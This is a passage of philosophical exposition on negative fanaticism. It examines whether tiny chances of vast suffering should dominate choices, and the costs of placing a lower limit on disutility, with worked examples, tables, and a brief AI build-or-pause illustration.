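Beckstead and Thomas say that their arguments count, if anything, especially strongly against negative timidity, partly because a floor on badness requires extreme risk-seeking.

### Changing the scale

Wilkinson recognises that some people will happily reject one of the trades in the chain, since that seems less odd than accepting fanaticism. He therefore offers an argument from a principle he calls scale independence. If one option is at least as good as another, it should remain so when the value of every possible outcome is multiplied by the same positive number. People can reasonably break this rule with money, because a hundredth dollar is worth less to them than the first. But Wilkinson applies the rule to moral value, and on his view each extra life of a given quality adds the same amount of value.

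His argument also applies to suffering if we swap "better" and "worse". Suppose Ana would not accept 1,000 certain years of suffering to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of any finite amount of suffering, however large. Would she accept one certain day of suffering to avoid that chance?

If she would, for some large enough amount, we can multiply both the certain day and the amount she risks by a million. The day becomes about 2,700 years, and she now refuses, because she would refuse even 1,000 years. She therefore decides differently in two choices that differ only in scale.

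If she would not accept even a second of discomfort to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of any finite amount of torment, she keeps to scale independence but faces a different problem. Somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that any finite amount of torment at the lower one is no worse for her than a second of discomfort at the higher one. Otherwise, a chain of small steps would lead her back to fanaticism. Wilkinson finds such a gap absurd, and points out that nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to know which side of it they are on.

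A floor on utility leads to the first problem, and a rule of ignoring sufficiently small probabilities leads to the second. The argument is weaker against people who prefer a floor, because they already think the number used in a decision need not grow in proportion to the amount of suffering. That gives them a reason to reject scale independence.

### Suffering in distant places

An old objection to some theories of population ethics is that they make the value of having a child depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. For example, if the best world is the one with the highest average welfare, the Egyptians matter because they affect the average. Most people find this absurd. The objection relies on *separability*, the principle that a choice should not depend on things it cannot affect.

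Separability leads to fanaticism if one also accepts *stochastic dominance*. Under this principle, one gamble is worse than another if, for every level of badness, it is at least as likely to turn out that badly or worse, and for some level it is more likely. Russell gives a short proof for goods, building on an argument by Beckstead and Thomas. Here is the proof with torment in place of the goods.

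Ben must choose between one certain year of torment and a 1% chance of 101 years. A distant galaxy that he cannot affect may also contain torment. The galaxy contains none in exactly the 1% of cases where his gamble would turn out badly. In the other 99%, it contains between 1 and 100 years, with each whole number equally likely. The total torment in the two places is then as follows.

| Total years of torment | Probability if Ben takes the certain year | Probability if Ben takes the gamble |
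|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 2 to 100 (each number) | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble is worse, because the only difference is that it turns a 0.01% chance of 1 year into a 0.01% chance of 101 years. So Ben should take the certain year. By separability, the galaxy shouldn't affect his choice, so he should also take it if the galaxy is empty. The same argument works for any probability. For example, a certain year of suffering is better than a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion and one years.

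The proof also assumes that a given amount of suffering here can always be matched by some amount far away, and the other way round. Russell calls the version of this assumption for bad outcomes Negative Compensation. It fails if, past some point, more torment in a galaxy hardly makes things worse.

### The Indus Valley

In Ben's case, the torment in the galaxy depends on the same chance event as his own gamble. In one of Wilkinson's arguments, the unaffected events are unrelated to the choice. His example is the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. Archaeologists know less about it than about Egypt.

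Suppose Carla rejects fanaticism. She thinks one certain year of torment is not better than a one-in-a-billion chance of any finite amount, however large. She is also very unsure how good or bad life was in the Indus Valley. If her uncertainty covers a wide enough range, and extreme possibilities become rarer slowly enough, stochastic dominance requires her to choose the certain year. The certain year makes every possible total one year worse, which barely raises the chance that the total is worse than any given level. The gamble makes the total enormously worse in one case out of a billion. When the range of her uncertainty is on the order of a billion years or more, the gamble raises that chance by more than the certain year does, at every level.

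Carla could study the Indus Valley for years until she knew exactly how good or bad life there was. The past would then add a fixed amount to both options, and she presumably thinks that a fixed amount shouldn't change her choice, so she would go back to thinking that the certain year is not better. She knows in advance that she would conclude this whatever she discovered, yet until she does the research she has to say that the certain year is better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. If Carla instead lets the fixed amount change her choice, she faces the original Egyptian problem, since what happened thousands of years ago affects what she should do now.

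This kind of uncertainty may be common. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is great enough for stochastic dominance alone to favour many long shots, at least those with probabilities of one in a billion or higher. But Tarsney does not accept fanaticism. He thinks stochastic dominance is the only rule for choosing between gambles, and that where it doesn't rank two options, neither is better. Russell calls this a half-hearted rejection of fanaticism, because Tarsney's view still permits accepting a certain harm to avoid a tiny risk.

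### Russell's coin-flip lottery

Russell uses a lottery to show that separability has a problem of its own. He credits the result to Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, and its use in population ethics to Zachary Goodsell. The version below replaces happy lives with lives of torment.

In lottery W, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first flip lands heads, two people live in torment, and that number doubles with each additional flip needed. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but one fewer victim in each outcome, so W is worse than either by stochastic dominance.

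Suppose there is one lottery here and another in a distant galaxy. By separability, replacing X with W here makes things worse, and so does replacing Y with W there. So two copies of W must be worse than X and Y together. But Russell defines X and Y using an extra coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X has one victim and Y has twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y switch.

| Extra coin, and the flip on which the first coin lands heads | Heads, 1st | Heads, 2nd | Heads, 3rd | Tails, 1st | Tails, 2nd | Tails, 3rd |
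|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Two copies of W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X still has the right probabilities, with one victim half the time, three a quarter of the time, and so on. But X and Y together always have exactly as many victims as two copies of W, so they cannot be better than those two copies. If only the number of victims matters, separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other.

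Russell sees two ways to keep part of separability. One is to apply it only to gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes. Ben's case has 101 possible totals, so it still leads to fanaticism. But Russell doubts that this restriction is well motivated. If Ben should ignore the galaxy because he can't affect it, that reason seems to apply just as well when there are infinitely many possibilities there.

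The other way is to keep separability in full and give up the assumption that, for any amount of suffering in one place, some amount in another would be just as bad. One could measure how bad things are here on a scale with a limit, do the same for the distant galaxy, and add the two numbers. A person who maximised the expected total would satisfy both separability and stochastic dominance without being a fanatic.

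The Indus Valley argument leads to a similar contradiction. It relies on the principle that if one option would not be better than another whatever you learned, it is not better now. Russell shows that this principle and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism. Suppose a fanatic compares two independent lotteries like W, one of which has slightly less bad outcomes and is therefore better. Whatever the result of the other lottery, its number of victims will be finite. Once the fanatic learns that number, the slightly better lottery no longer looks better, because its own expected number of victims is infinite.

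The same idea causes trouble for anyone who thinks that some kinds of suffering cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose that a long, dull illness is neither better nor worse than a few hours of agony, nor equally bad, and that this would still be true if either were a minute shorter. In a coin toss, Dora gets the illness on heads and the agony on tails, while Eli gets the agony on heads and the illness on tails, so their prospects are equally bad. If someone shortens Dora's illness by a minute, her prospect becomes better than Eli's. But however the coin lands, one of them gets the illness and the other gets the agony, so her outcome is not better than his. Russell considers this a smaller problem, and he prefers to think that all outcomes can be ranked.

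### Wilkinson's answer

The contradiction in Russell's lottery arises because events in the two places are linked, so that whenever X has one victim, Y has many. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* therefore applies separability only when the unaffected events are statistically independent of the options. What happened in ancient Egypt usually tells us nothing about how a present gamble will turn out. Russell's lottery and Ben's galaxy violate this condition, but the argument from wide uncertainty about the distant past meets it and so still leads to fanaticism.

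Wilkinson needs a reason to accept this restricted principle that doesn't equally support the unrestricted one. One possible reason is that linked events can hedge a risk or double it, so they may reasonably affect a choice. He rejects this because the restricted principle, combined with stochastic dominance, implies almost everything that expected value theory does, including neutrality about ordinary risks. He also rejects the idea that a verdict holds now if it would hold whatever one learned, because Russell's argument shows that it conflicts with fanaticism.

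He settles on a weaker version. Suppose that, whichever fact a person learned, they would face the same two options changed only by a fixed amount, and would prefer the same one every time. Then they should prefer it now. This covers Carla, since learning about the Indus Valley only adds a fixed amount to both her options. It does not cover two lotteries like W, because the comparison left after learning the result of one depends on that result. It might be two victims against a lottery, or four.

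Wilkinson says that, as far as he can tell, the restricted principle is compatible with stochastic dominance and fanaticism, but he doesn't prove it. Even if he is right, his answer weakens the appeal to Egypt. A fanatic still has to let distant events affect a choice when they are linked to it in the way that X and Y are, while someone who adds two limited scales never has to. The argument works best against people who put a single limit on the badness of the whole world, since for them even unrelated events can affect a choice. It is also a problem for anyone who hoped to accept fanaticism without expected value theory, since they would end up accepting nearly all of that theory.

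### When only one kind of fanaticism follows

Russell has another argument that avoids full separability, but its assumptions imply only that *at least one* of positive and negative fanaticism is true. He assumes stochastic dominance, that a fixed amount of distant good or bad cannot change a choice, and that a verdict holds now if it would hold after learning either answer to a yes-or-no question. He also assumes that good and bad outcomes in one place can always be matched in another, and that every 50–50 gamble between a good and a bad outcome is good, bad or neutral.

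Negative fanaticism can be true even if positive fanaticism is false. Suppose someone is cautious about risks to happy lives because each extra happy life adds half as much utility as the one before. Utility then has an upper limit, so positive fanaticism is false. If adding the same lives to every outcome doesn't change how the options rank, the same caution has to apply to unhappy lives. Each extra unhappy life is then twice as bad as the one before, so the total badness has no limit and negative fanaticism is true. On these numbers, one certain unhappy life is better than a one-in-a-trillion chance of only 40 unhappy lives, since 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than a trillion.

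If we reverse the pattern, so that each extra unhappy life is half as bad as the last, their total badness has a limit. The value of happy lives then has no upper limit, and positive fanaticism is true instead. So the argument about suffering also needs the premise that people should not be risk-seeking about it, which most people would probably accept. But someone as cautious as the example requires has a much more extreme view than expected value theory. For them, 40 unhappy lives are enough to justify a sacrifice that expected value theory would justify only for a trillion.

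### Uncertainty about value

Szabo and colleagues showed that someone who is unsure whether badness has a limit can still end up a fanatic when the ratings of different moral theories share a common scale. Beckstead and Thomas reach the same conclusion without a common scale.

They assume that the person's preferences rank gambles by expected utility, as does every theory in which the person has some credence. They also assume that if every such theory ranks option A at least as high as option B, the person does not prefer B, and that if at least one of those theories also ranks A strictly higher, the person prefers A. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with every weight above zero. If one theory has no lower limit on utility, the person's utility therefore has none either.

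Suppose a theory with a floor of 1,000 extinctions has a weight of 0.999999 and a theory with no floor has a weight of 0.000001. For a torment as bad as a trillion extinctions, the first contributes about 1,000 to the total and the second contributes a million. If the second weight were smaller, the second theory would still outweigh the first, but it would take more torment.

The argument also applies to suffering if none of the theories implies that more suffering is better without limit, since such a theory could cancel out the others. A similar assumption about extra happy lives is harder to accept, because their value is more controversial. The argument's main weakness is its assumption that people should use expected utility to handle moral uncertainty. Gustafsson and Torpman propose that people should simply follow the theory they find most likely, and others deny that there are any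 rules for handling moral uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas say their result could be taken as an objection to using expected utility here, rather than as a reason to become reckless.

### Distrust of intuition

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In a third, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

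The last two mistakes are about small chances of harm, so they are especially relevant to negative fanaticism. They show that people sometimes ignore risks they should care about. But a 1% risk is very different from a risk of one in 10²¹, and the studies don't show that people should care about risks that small.

Wilkinson also considers an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Smith. Smith points out that nobody can calculate with unlimited precision, so any sensible rule must allow a margin of error. He concludes that if people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they should also be allowed to ignore those with a probability of almost zero. Wilkinson answers that this new rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three in a million, and eventually everything. He notes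 that Smith's preferred version lets the margin shrink to fit the gamble, so it doesn't rule out fanaticism.

### A gamble worse than all its outcomes

Russell's lottery W is a *St Petersburg gamble*. If the stakes are years of torment instead of victims, each possible outcome adds one year to the expected total, so the expected total is infinite. An expected-value maximiser would rather suffer a billion years for certain than take the gamble, even though it has a 31 in 32 chance of leading to 32 years or fewer. The gamble always leads to a finite number of years, and whatever that number is, the maximiser would rather suffer it for certain than take the gamble.

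This does not depend on expected value theory. Beckstead and Thomas show how to build such a gamble from recklessness alone, and the same method works for bad outcomes. For any harm, negative fanaticism implies that there is a second harm so bad that a 1/2 chance of it is worse than the first for certain. There is also a third so bad that a 1/4 chance of it is worse than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of the second harm, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on is worse than each harm in the series, and therefore worse than any of its possible outcomes.

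Beckstead and Thomas consider this a serious objection to recklessness. A fanatic has to reject one of two principles that Beckstead and Thomas find compelling. The first is that an option that never turns out worse than another is at least as good. The second, in the form that matters for suffering, is that a gamble is worse than another if it is worse than every possible outcome of the other. Two independent copies of the St Petersburg gamble violate the second principle, because each is worse than every outcome of the other, but neither is the worse gamble.

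A dealer could exploit this. Suppose Farid faces the St Petersburg gamble in years of torment. The dealer plays a separate copy, shows him the result, and offers to cancel his gamble if he accepts that number of years plus another 1,000. If the result is 4, he accepts 1,004 certain years, because the expected total from his own gamble is infinite. He would accept the offer whatever the result was. But before the dealer played, Farid would have refused to exchange his gamble for a copy with 1,000 extra years attached, since that is worse. He can see in advance that he will end up with the worse gamble anyway, and the dealer could have asked for a million extra years. This is a money pump, a series of choices that each look reasonable but together lead to a sure loss.

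Wilkinson's weaker principle about learning removes the contradiction, because it doesn't require Farid to decide now as he would after seeing the result, but it doesn't protect him from the dealer. He could resolve in advance to refuse the offer, but when the time came he would have to turn down what he considers the better option. A fanatic can also point out that the pump only works if the possible torment has no limit. With a limit of 1,024 years, the expected total is only about 11 years, and Farid would refuse most offers. But to escape the problem completely, the fanatic would have to be certain of such a limit, and that certainty would remove much of the reason to worry about unbounded suffering.

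### Endless torment

Fanaticism is about finite outcomes, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that it leads to what they call *infinity obsession*. For suffering, this means that any chance of endless torment, however small, is worse than any finite harm for certain. For example, negative fanaticism implies that some finite torment is so bad that a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is worse than a certain harm lasting a million years. Endless torment is worse than that finite torment, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of endless torment is also worse than the million years of harm.

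A finite fanatic stops caring about a fixed stake once its probability is low enough, whereas someone obsessed with infinity cares about an infinite outcome at any probability above zero. With a slightly stronger assumption, Beckstead and Thomas show that even small differences in the probability of an infinite outcome outweigh everything else. Such a person would accept an almost certain trillion years of torment to reduce the chance of endless torment from two in 10³⁰ to one in 10³⁰. A similar argument suggests that this person would treat any chance of a St Petersburg gamble the same way, even though all its outcomes are finite.

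Wilkinson accepts the simpler form of this conclusion. His paper starts with a donor who can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better, even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. A negative fanatic would have to let the person die to remove an equally small chance of infinitely many lives of torment.

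Beckstead and Thomas worry that someone obsessed with infinite outcomes might have no idea what to do, because nobody can rule out that their actions affect the chance of such an outcome, and nobody can estimate the effect. They imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain that infinite goods are impossible, yet spends nearly all its resources looking for them instead of creating a utopia. The equivalent for suffering would be a civilisation that neglected great misery among its own people to become slightly more certain that endless torment could never happen.

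One reply relies on what Bostrom calls an empirical stabilising assumption, that whatever is best for finite outcomes is also roughly best overall. Beckstead and Thomas find this fairly plausible for goods in our present situation, because a flourishing civilisation would create enormous finite value and would also be best placed to achieve infinite value, if that is possible. But they point out that even if the assumption holds, people would have strange reasons for acting. For example, their main reason to avoid smoking would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give them infinite value.

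The assumption is less secure for torment. Preventing someone from building vast numbers of suffering minds would probably also reduce the risk of endless torment, since both require similar technology. But a flourishing civilisation would be best placed to create both infinite value and infinite suffering. The choice that most reduces the chance of infinite suffering could therefore give up nearly all the good the future might have held.

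## The view that badness has a lower limit

People who reject fanaticism but still want to weigh outcomes by their probabilities can put a lower limit on utility. They don't have to ignore small probabilities or doubt that vast suffering is possible.

### A function with a floor

One function that does this is

u(S) = −B(1 − e^(−S/k)).

Here S is the amount of suffering in person-years of torment, −B is the floor, and k sets how quickly the score approaches the floor. The constant e is about 2.718. When S is far below k, the score is close to −B × S/k, so twice as much suffering is almost exactly twice as bad. As S grows, e^(−S/k) shrinks towards zero and the score approaches −B but never falls below it.

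Suppose that k is 10¹⁰ person-years, which is about what everyone alive would endure in fifteen months of torment.

| Person-years of torment (S) | Score |
|---|---|
| 10⁸ | −0.00995 B |
| 10¹⁰ | −0.632 B |
| 10¹¹ | −0.99995 B |
| 10²⁰ | −B, to any precision anyone would need |

The worst possible threat scores −B, so a chance p of it lowers the expected score by at most p × B. A small certain harm of s person-years lowers it by about B × s/k. Accepting the certain harm to avert the threat is therefore worthwhile only if s is less than about p × k, however many victims the threat involves.

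Bostrom's Pascal put the chance that the mugger was telling the truth at 1 in 10 quadrillion. If the mugger threatened torment instead of promising happy days, p × k would be a millionth of a person-year. Pascal would accept at most about 32 seconds of torment to avoid the threat, however large a number the mugger named. Kosonen points out that Pascal would still pay a little, because avoiding even a tiny chance of the worst outcome is worth something, and a mugger who kept coming back might eventually take everything.

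With a floor of −B, every score lies between −B and 0, so every expected value is finite. Even endless torment scores only −B. Without the floor, a series of torments, each ten times worse but only five times less likely than the one before, has infinite expected disvalue. With the floor, if the first torment has a probability of one in a million, the whole series has a probability of 1.25 in a million, so its expected disvalue is at most 0.00000125 × B.

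### Limiting badness or limiting the number

Two people could use this function for different reasons. Gita thinks that disvalue has a limit, and that 10¹¹ person-years of torment is already so close to it that 10²⁰ is hardly worse. Hugo thinks that 10²⁰ is a billion times worse, but he puts a limit on disutility because he doesn't think that avoiding the worse outcome justifies taking much more risk.

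Gita's claim about ethics is hard to believe. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical that the value of extra happy years has an upper limit, though they cite Bernard Williams for a classic defence of that idea. They are "especially skeptical" about a lower limit, because additional years of bad life don't seem to them to become less bad. If victims grow numb, their later years contain less suffering, which is different from the same suffering mattering less. Numbness also gives no reason to discount the suffering of a new victim, who has not had time to grow numb.

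Hugo's claim is about risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this pure risk seeking, meaning risk seeking about value itself and not only about the number of years or lives. Hugo avoids the odd claim that the billionth victim barely matters, but he needs some reason why a person should be so willing to gamble with outcomes they agree are vastly worse. His position also isn't possible in every theory of risk. Buchak's theory puts attitudes to risk into a separate function applied to probabilities, so a floor on utility is more naturally read as a limit on how bad things are, and Hugo would have to agree with Gita.

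For Gita and Hugo to really disagree, there must also be facts about *how much* worse one outcome is than another. The philosopher John Broome thinks that the question of how much worse is at best ambiguous, and that expected value theory can give it a meaning. If the scores define how much worse one outcome is than another, Gita and Hugo don't really disagree.

### Arguments for a floor

The St Petersburg game has long made people suspicious of unlimited payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that the ordinary version, played for money, isn't strictly a paradox, because it leads to no formal contradiction, only to the seemingly absurd conclusion that a rational person should pay millions for a single play.

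If we measure the prizes in the St. Petersburg game in utility, and utility has no limit, it doesn't help to answer that nobody has unlimited money to pay out or that an extra dollar matters less to a millionaire. *The St. Petersburg paradox* (Aumann 1977), a short discussion by the game theorist Robert Aumann, is a classic source for the conclusion that utility must therefore be bounded.

The usual foundations of expected utility theory support the same conclusion. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if they maximise expected utility. One of the axioms, *continuity*, requires that if prospect A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B.

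Kosonen explains why this rules out unbounded utility, and her argument works for torment too. Suppose the best prospect is no suffering, the middle one is a certain year of torment, and the worst is a St Petersburg gamble in years of torment. Continuity implies that some small enough chance of the gamble, with no suffering otherwise, is better than the certain year. But without a floor on utility, any positive chance of the gamble has an expected utility of minus infinity, so no chance is small enough. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore needs a floor, and a similar argument shows that they need a ceiling on good outcomes. For each of the four axioms, philosophers have also constructed a money pump against people who violate it.

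A fanatic could give up continuity, the axiom that someone who fears sufficiently terrible outcomes has most reason to doubt. Alternatively, *utility need not be bounded* makes a simple modification to the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, which are another foundation for expected utility theory. Every model of Savage's axioms is also a model of the modified ones, but the modified ones also allow unbounded utility, and the arguments from St Petersburg gambles no longer apply. So the axioms support a lower limit on badness only for someone who has a reason to prefer the original version.

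Arguments from *dominance* don't rely on continuity. The economist Peter Hammond used principles of this kind to rule out unbounded utility, and Russell and the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs used one called countable independence. Under this principle, replacing every possible result of a gamble with something worse makes the gamble worse, even if there are infinitely many possible results.

If badness has no lower limit, the St Petersburg gamble in torment is worse than each of its possible results. So if every result is replaced with a fresh play of the same gamble, the principle implies that the new arrangement is worse than the original. But the new arrangement just starts a fresh play whatever happens, so it is the same gamble, and it cannot be worse than itself.

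A lower limit on badness removes the contradiction because the gamble is then no longer worse than all its results. If k is 1,000 years, the gamble scores about −0.0101 B, which is as bad as roughly ten certain years. Farid, who accepted 1,004 certain years from a dealer to escape his gamble, would then refuse that trade.

These arguments are strong, but they concern the consistency of a person's preferences. Wilkinson finds it at least a little plausible that individuals should have bounded utility when only their own lives are at stake, but not at all plausible in moral choices, where a limit would make the right action depend on how good or bad people's lives were in ancient Egypt. A person may perhaps decide how much of their own suffering to risk, but it is less clear that they may take the same attitude to other people's suffering.

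### Gambling near the floor

Suppose a government must choose between 10¹¹ person-years of torment for certain and a gamble with a 99.99% chance of 10²⁰ person-years and a 0.01% chance of none. With k at 10¹⁰, the certain torment scores −0.99995 B and the gamble −0.9999 B, so the function ranks the gamble higher. Yet the gamble carries about a billion times as much expected suffering, and it almost always leads to a billion times as much suffering in fact.

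This happens because the first 10¹¹ person-years of torment already bring the function close to its floor. Any further torment makes the outcome only slightly worse, so any chance of avoiding torment better than about 1 in 22,000 is enough to justify the gamble. The result would be the same if the larger number were 10⁸⁰ instead of 10²⁰.

This is the extreme risk seeking that makes negative timidity especially implausible to Beckstead and Thomas. It also explains how a floor breaks their chain of trades. If the chain starts with 100 people tortured for a year, someone who uses this function agrees that each step makes things worse until there are 10¹¹ victims, then counts every later step as an improvement.

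The gamble scores better than the certain outcome even if its lucky result is still terrible. If that result is a billion person-years of torment instead of none, the gamble scores about −0.99991 B, compared with −0.99995 B for the certain outcome. This weakens a possible defence of the function, that the chance of nobody being tormented has a special importance and a decent person would take a long shot at it.

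Another curve could confine the problem to a narrower range. Suppose the score falls in a straight line until it reaches the floor at 10¹¹ person-years, and stays there. People who use this curve are neutral about risk as long as every possible outcome is above the floor, but they still prefer a 99.99% chance of 10²⁰ person-years to 10¹¹ for certain. A curve that keeps falling at the same rate or faster has no floor. Any curve with a floor therefore has to flatten somewhere, and people who use it will gamble near that point.

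The flattening also gives small goods too much weight. Kosonen compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads leads to many unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. In the second, heads leads to far more unhappy lives and tails gives two people lollipops. If heads means 10¹² person-years of torment in the first toss and 10²⁰ in the second, the scores for those two amounts of torment differ by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of B. Almost any value for the extra lollipop would outweigh that difference. Kosonen finds this ethically untenable.

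### Worse for everyone

A floor on badness can also imply that we should choose an option that is worse for every person. Suppose there are two groups of a billion people. In the first option, a fair coin determines which group suffers ten years of torment. In the second, there is a 70% chance that both groups suffer for ten years and a 30% chance that neither does.

| Option | Each person's chance of torment | Expected person-years | Score |
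|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one group suffers | 50% | 10 billion | −0.632 B |
| Both suffer or neither does | 70% | 14 billion | −0.605 B |

Everyone would prefer the first option, whatever their attitude to risk, because it gives them a smaller chance of exactly the same torment. But the second option scores higher, because the second group's suffering adds less badness than the first group's.

The example adapts one of Kosonen's about good lives. She proves that any rule violates *Ex Ante Pareto* if it ranks outcomes by total well-being but puts a ceiling and a floor on the utility of that total. *Ex Ante Pareto* is the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else.

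In her proof for the floor, a coin flip will either raise or lower one person's well-being by the same fixed amount. Suppose that refusing the flip is always at least as good overall, however badly off everyone else is. Each further loss must then count at least as much as the one before, so the total has no floor. A rule with a floor must therefore rank taking the flip above refusing it at some level of suffering elsewhere, even if the person has good reason to refuse.

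This is awkward for utilitarians, who often use Ex Ante Pareto to defend their view against rivals that give special weight to equality or to the worst off. Kosonen adds that rules that ignore small probabilities also violate the principle, so it is no reason to prefer them to a floor. It is a reason to accept fanaticism, at least for someone who thinks the principle matters more than the dominance arguments.

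### Lingering doubt

Limits on utility are supposed to keep unlikely possibilities from determining a choice, but they can also have the opposite effect. Beckstead and Thomas show this with a case called "Lingering doubt". In a utopia, historians have good evidence that life was also excellent in the past, but they can't rule out a conspiracy that faked the records to hide a terrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the records were faked.

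If utility has a ceiling, the second policy can be better. Benefiting everyone adds almost nothing if the past was good, because the world is already close to the ceiling, while benefiting a few people adds more if the past was bad, because the world is far from it. Beckstead and Thomas think a benefit to everyone alive should still count heavily, even if it isn't quite certain.

They say similar problems arise if badness has a lower limit. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that history contained 3 × 10¹¹ person-years of torment, and a 0.1% chance that the records are fake and it contained none. A billion people alive now are about to endure a year of torment each. One programme would spare all of them, but only if the records are real. Another would spare one person, and only if the records are fake.

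With k at 10¹⁰, sparing a billion people improves the expected score by about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ of B. Sparing one person improves it by about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ of B, so the second programme is ten times better. The records are unlikely to be fake, but that is the only case in which the score is well above its lower limit.

The exponential curve avoids a simpler version of this problem. A known amount of past torment, T, can't reverse a choice between two options that differ only in how much suffering they contain, because it multiplies every later difference in the score by the same factor, e^(−T/k). Uncertain past torment can't reverse the choice either, if it is unrelated to the options. The problem in the example arises because the programmes' effects depend on which history is real.

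But the factor does change how suffering compares with anything scored separately. After 3 × 10¹¹ person-years of torment, the factor is about one in ten trillion. Preventing a new atrocity would then count for less than a small pleasure simply because so many people had already suffered.

### Where to put the floor

Some of these results would matter less if the lower limit were so low that no realistic outcome came near it. But the limit also has to be high enough to stop tiny chances of torment from determining the decision, and it is hard to meet both conditions.

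The choice between building and pausing AI shows the difficulty. In that example, extinction had a value of −1, and building was ten times as likely as pausing to cause mass torment. Suppose the torment is so vast that its value is −B, making it B times as bad as extinction.

| B, in extinctions | Chance of torment that is as bad as certain extinction | Chance of torment from building at which pausing becomes better |
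|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 327,000 | 1 in 327,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 3 billion |

In the top row, even endless torment for trillions of minds is only twice as bad as extinction. Someone with this floor would accept a 49% chance of that torment to avoid certain extinction, and worrying separately about suffering risks would make little difference to their choices. In the bottom row, the floor still formally rules out fanaticism, but a one-in-a-billion chance of such torment can outweigh the survival of humanity.

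Setting the floor has much the same effect as deciding which probabilities are too small to matter, and the mathematics does not determine where it should go. It also means deciding how much worse than extinction a future can be, so it is more than a technical choice. Two people who agree about every probability can disagree about whether to build an AI only because one sets the floor at 1,000 times as bad as extinction and the other at a million times.

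B also can't be chosen independently of k. Suppose someone judges that ten million person-years of torment are a thousandth as bad as extinction. The curve is almost straight at that scale, so B must be about k/10¹⁰ extinctions. If k is 10¹⁰, B is only about one extinction. Raising B to 327,000 requires a k of about 3.3 × 10¹⁵. The earlier gamble then looks as bad as it should, because 10¹¹ person-years now takes badness only a tiny part of the way to its lower limit. But the same mistake reappears in the choice between a certain 3.3 × 10¹⁶ person-years and a 99.99% chance of any larger amount.

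Anyone who holds this view must also say what the floor applies to. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill about how hard it is to achieve a nearly ideal future, considers the value of the whole universe the most natural answer. But the universe may be far larger than the part we can observe, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity's actions would then change the total very little, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough distance. In practice, people who accept such a floor would therefore weigh outcomes much as they would without one.

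A universe-wide limit would also do little to stop the mugger. If k were 10⁵⁰ person-years, a threat with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion could justify accepting 10³⁴ person-years of torment for certain to avert it.

The alternative is to limit how much difference humanity can make. This allows a much higher floor, but Forethought points out that it violates stochastic dominance. Suppose a coin toss will lead to vast torment on heads and none on tails, and someone can swap the two results and also shorten the torment by a day. The swap is an improvement, because the chances stay the same and the bad outcome becomes slightly less bad. But a rule that scores differences counts the swap as preventing torment on heads and causing it on tails. If the rule's limit for harm caused is larger than its limit for harm prevented, it rejects the swap.

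### Limited goods and unlimited bads

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that any meaningful lower limit on value is implausible. Their argument depends on whether goods and bads are scored separately or together.

If someone scores them separately and then adds the results, they face a version of the lollipop problem without any gamble. They must accept that in a world that already has 10¹² person-years of torment, adding another 10²⁰ would be worth it for one lollipop. Hugo can't defend this as an attitude to risk, because both outcomes are certain. The trade is justified only if the extra torment really is almost harmless, as Gita believes.

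If proponents of this view subtract the bads from the goods before putting a floor of −B on the result, more torment can outweigh a lollipop again. But if the world is already close to the floor, they would accept a coin flip between an arbitrarily large amount of extra torment and enough good to make up for all the existing torment. The flip has an expected value of about −B/2, while leaving things alone has a value of about −B.

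This leads the essay to an asymmetric proposal, in which goods have an upper limit but bads have no meaningful lower limit. It describes the version that scores goods and bads separately as perhaps the least implausible bounded view. The proposal treats them differently because someone could always make a terrible future twice as bad by making it larger or the suffering more intense, whereas a solar system full of free and happy people may already seem close to as good as a future needs to be.

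If goodness has an upper limit but badness has no lower limit, the argument from vast suffering is stronger, because a tiny chance of an enormously good future can no longer cancel out a tiny chance of torment. The essay notes that even a minute proportion of bad things could then outweigh any utopia. In its example, the best feasible future has a value of 1, extinction 0, and the worst feasible future −10,000. Extinction is then better than a future that would otherwise certainly be the best one, if the chance of the worst future is even slightly less than 1 in 10,000.

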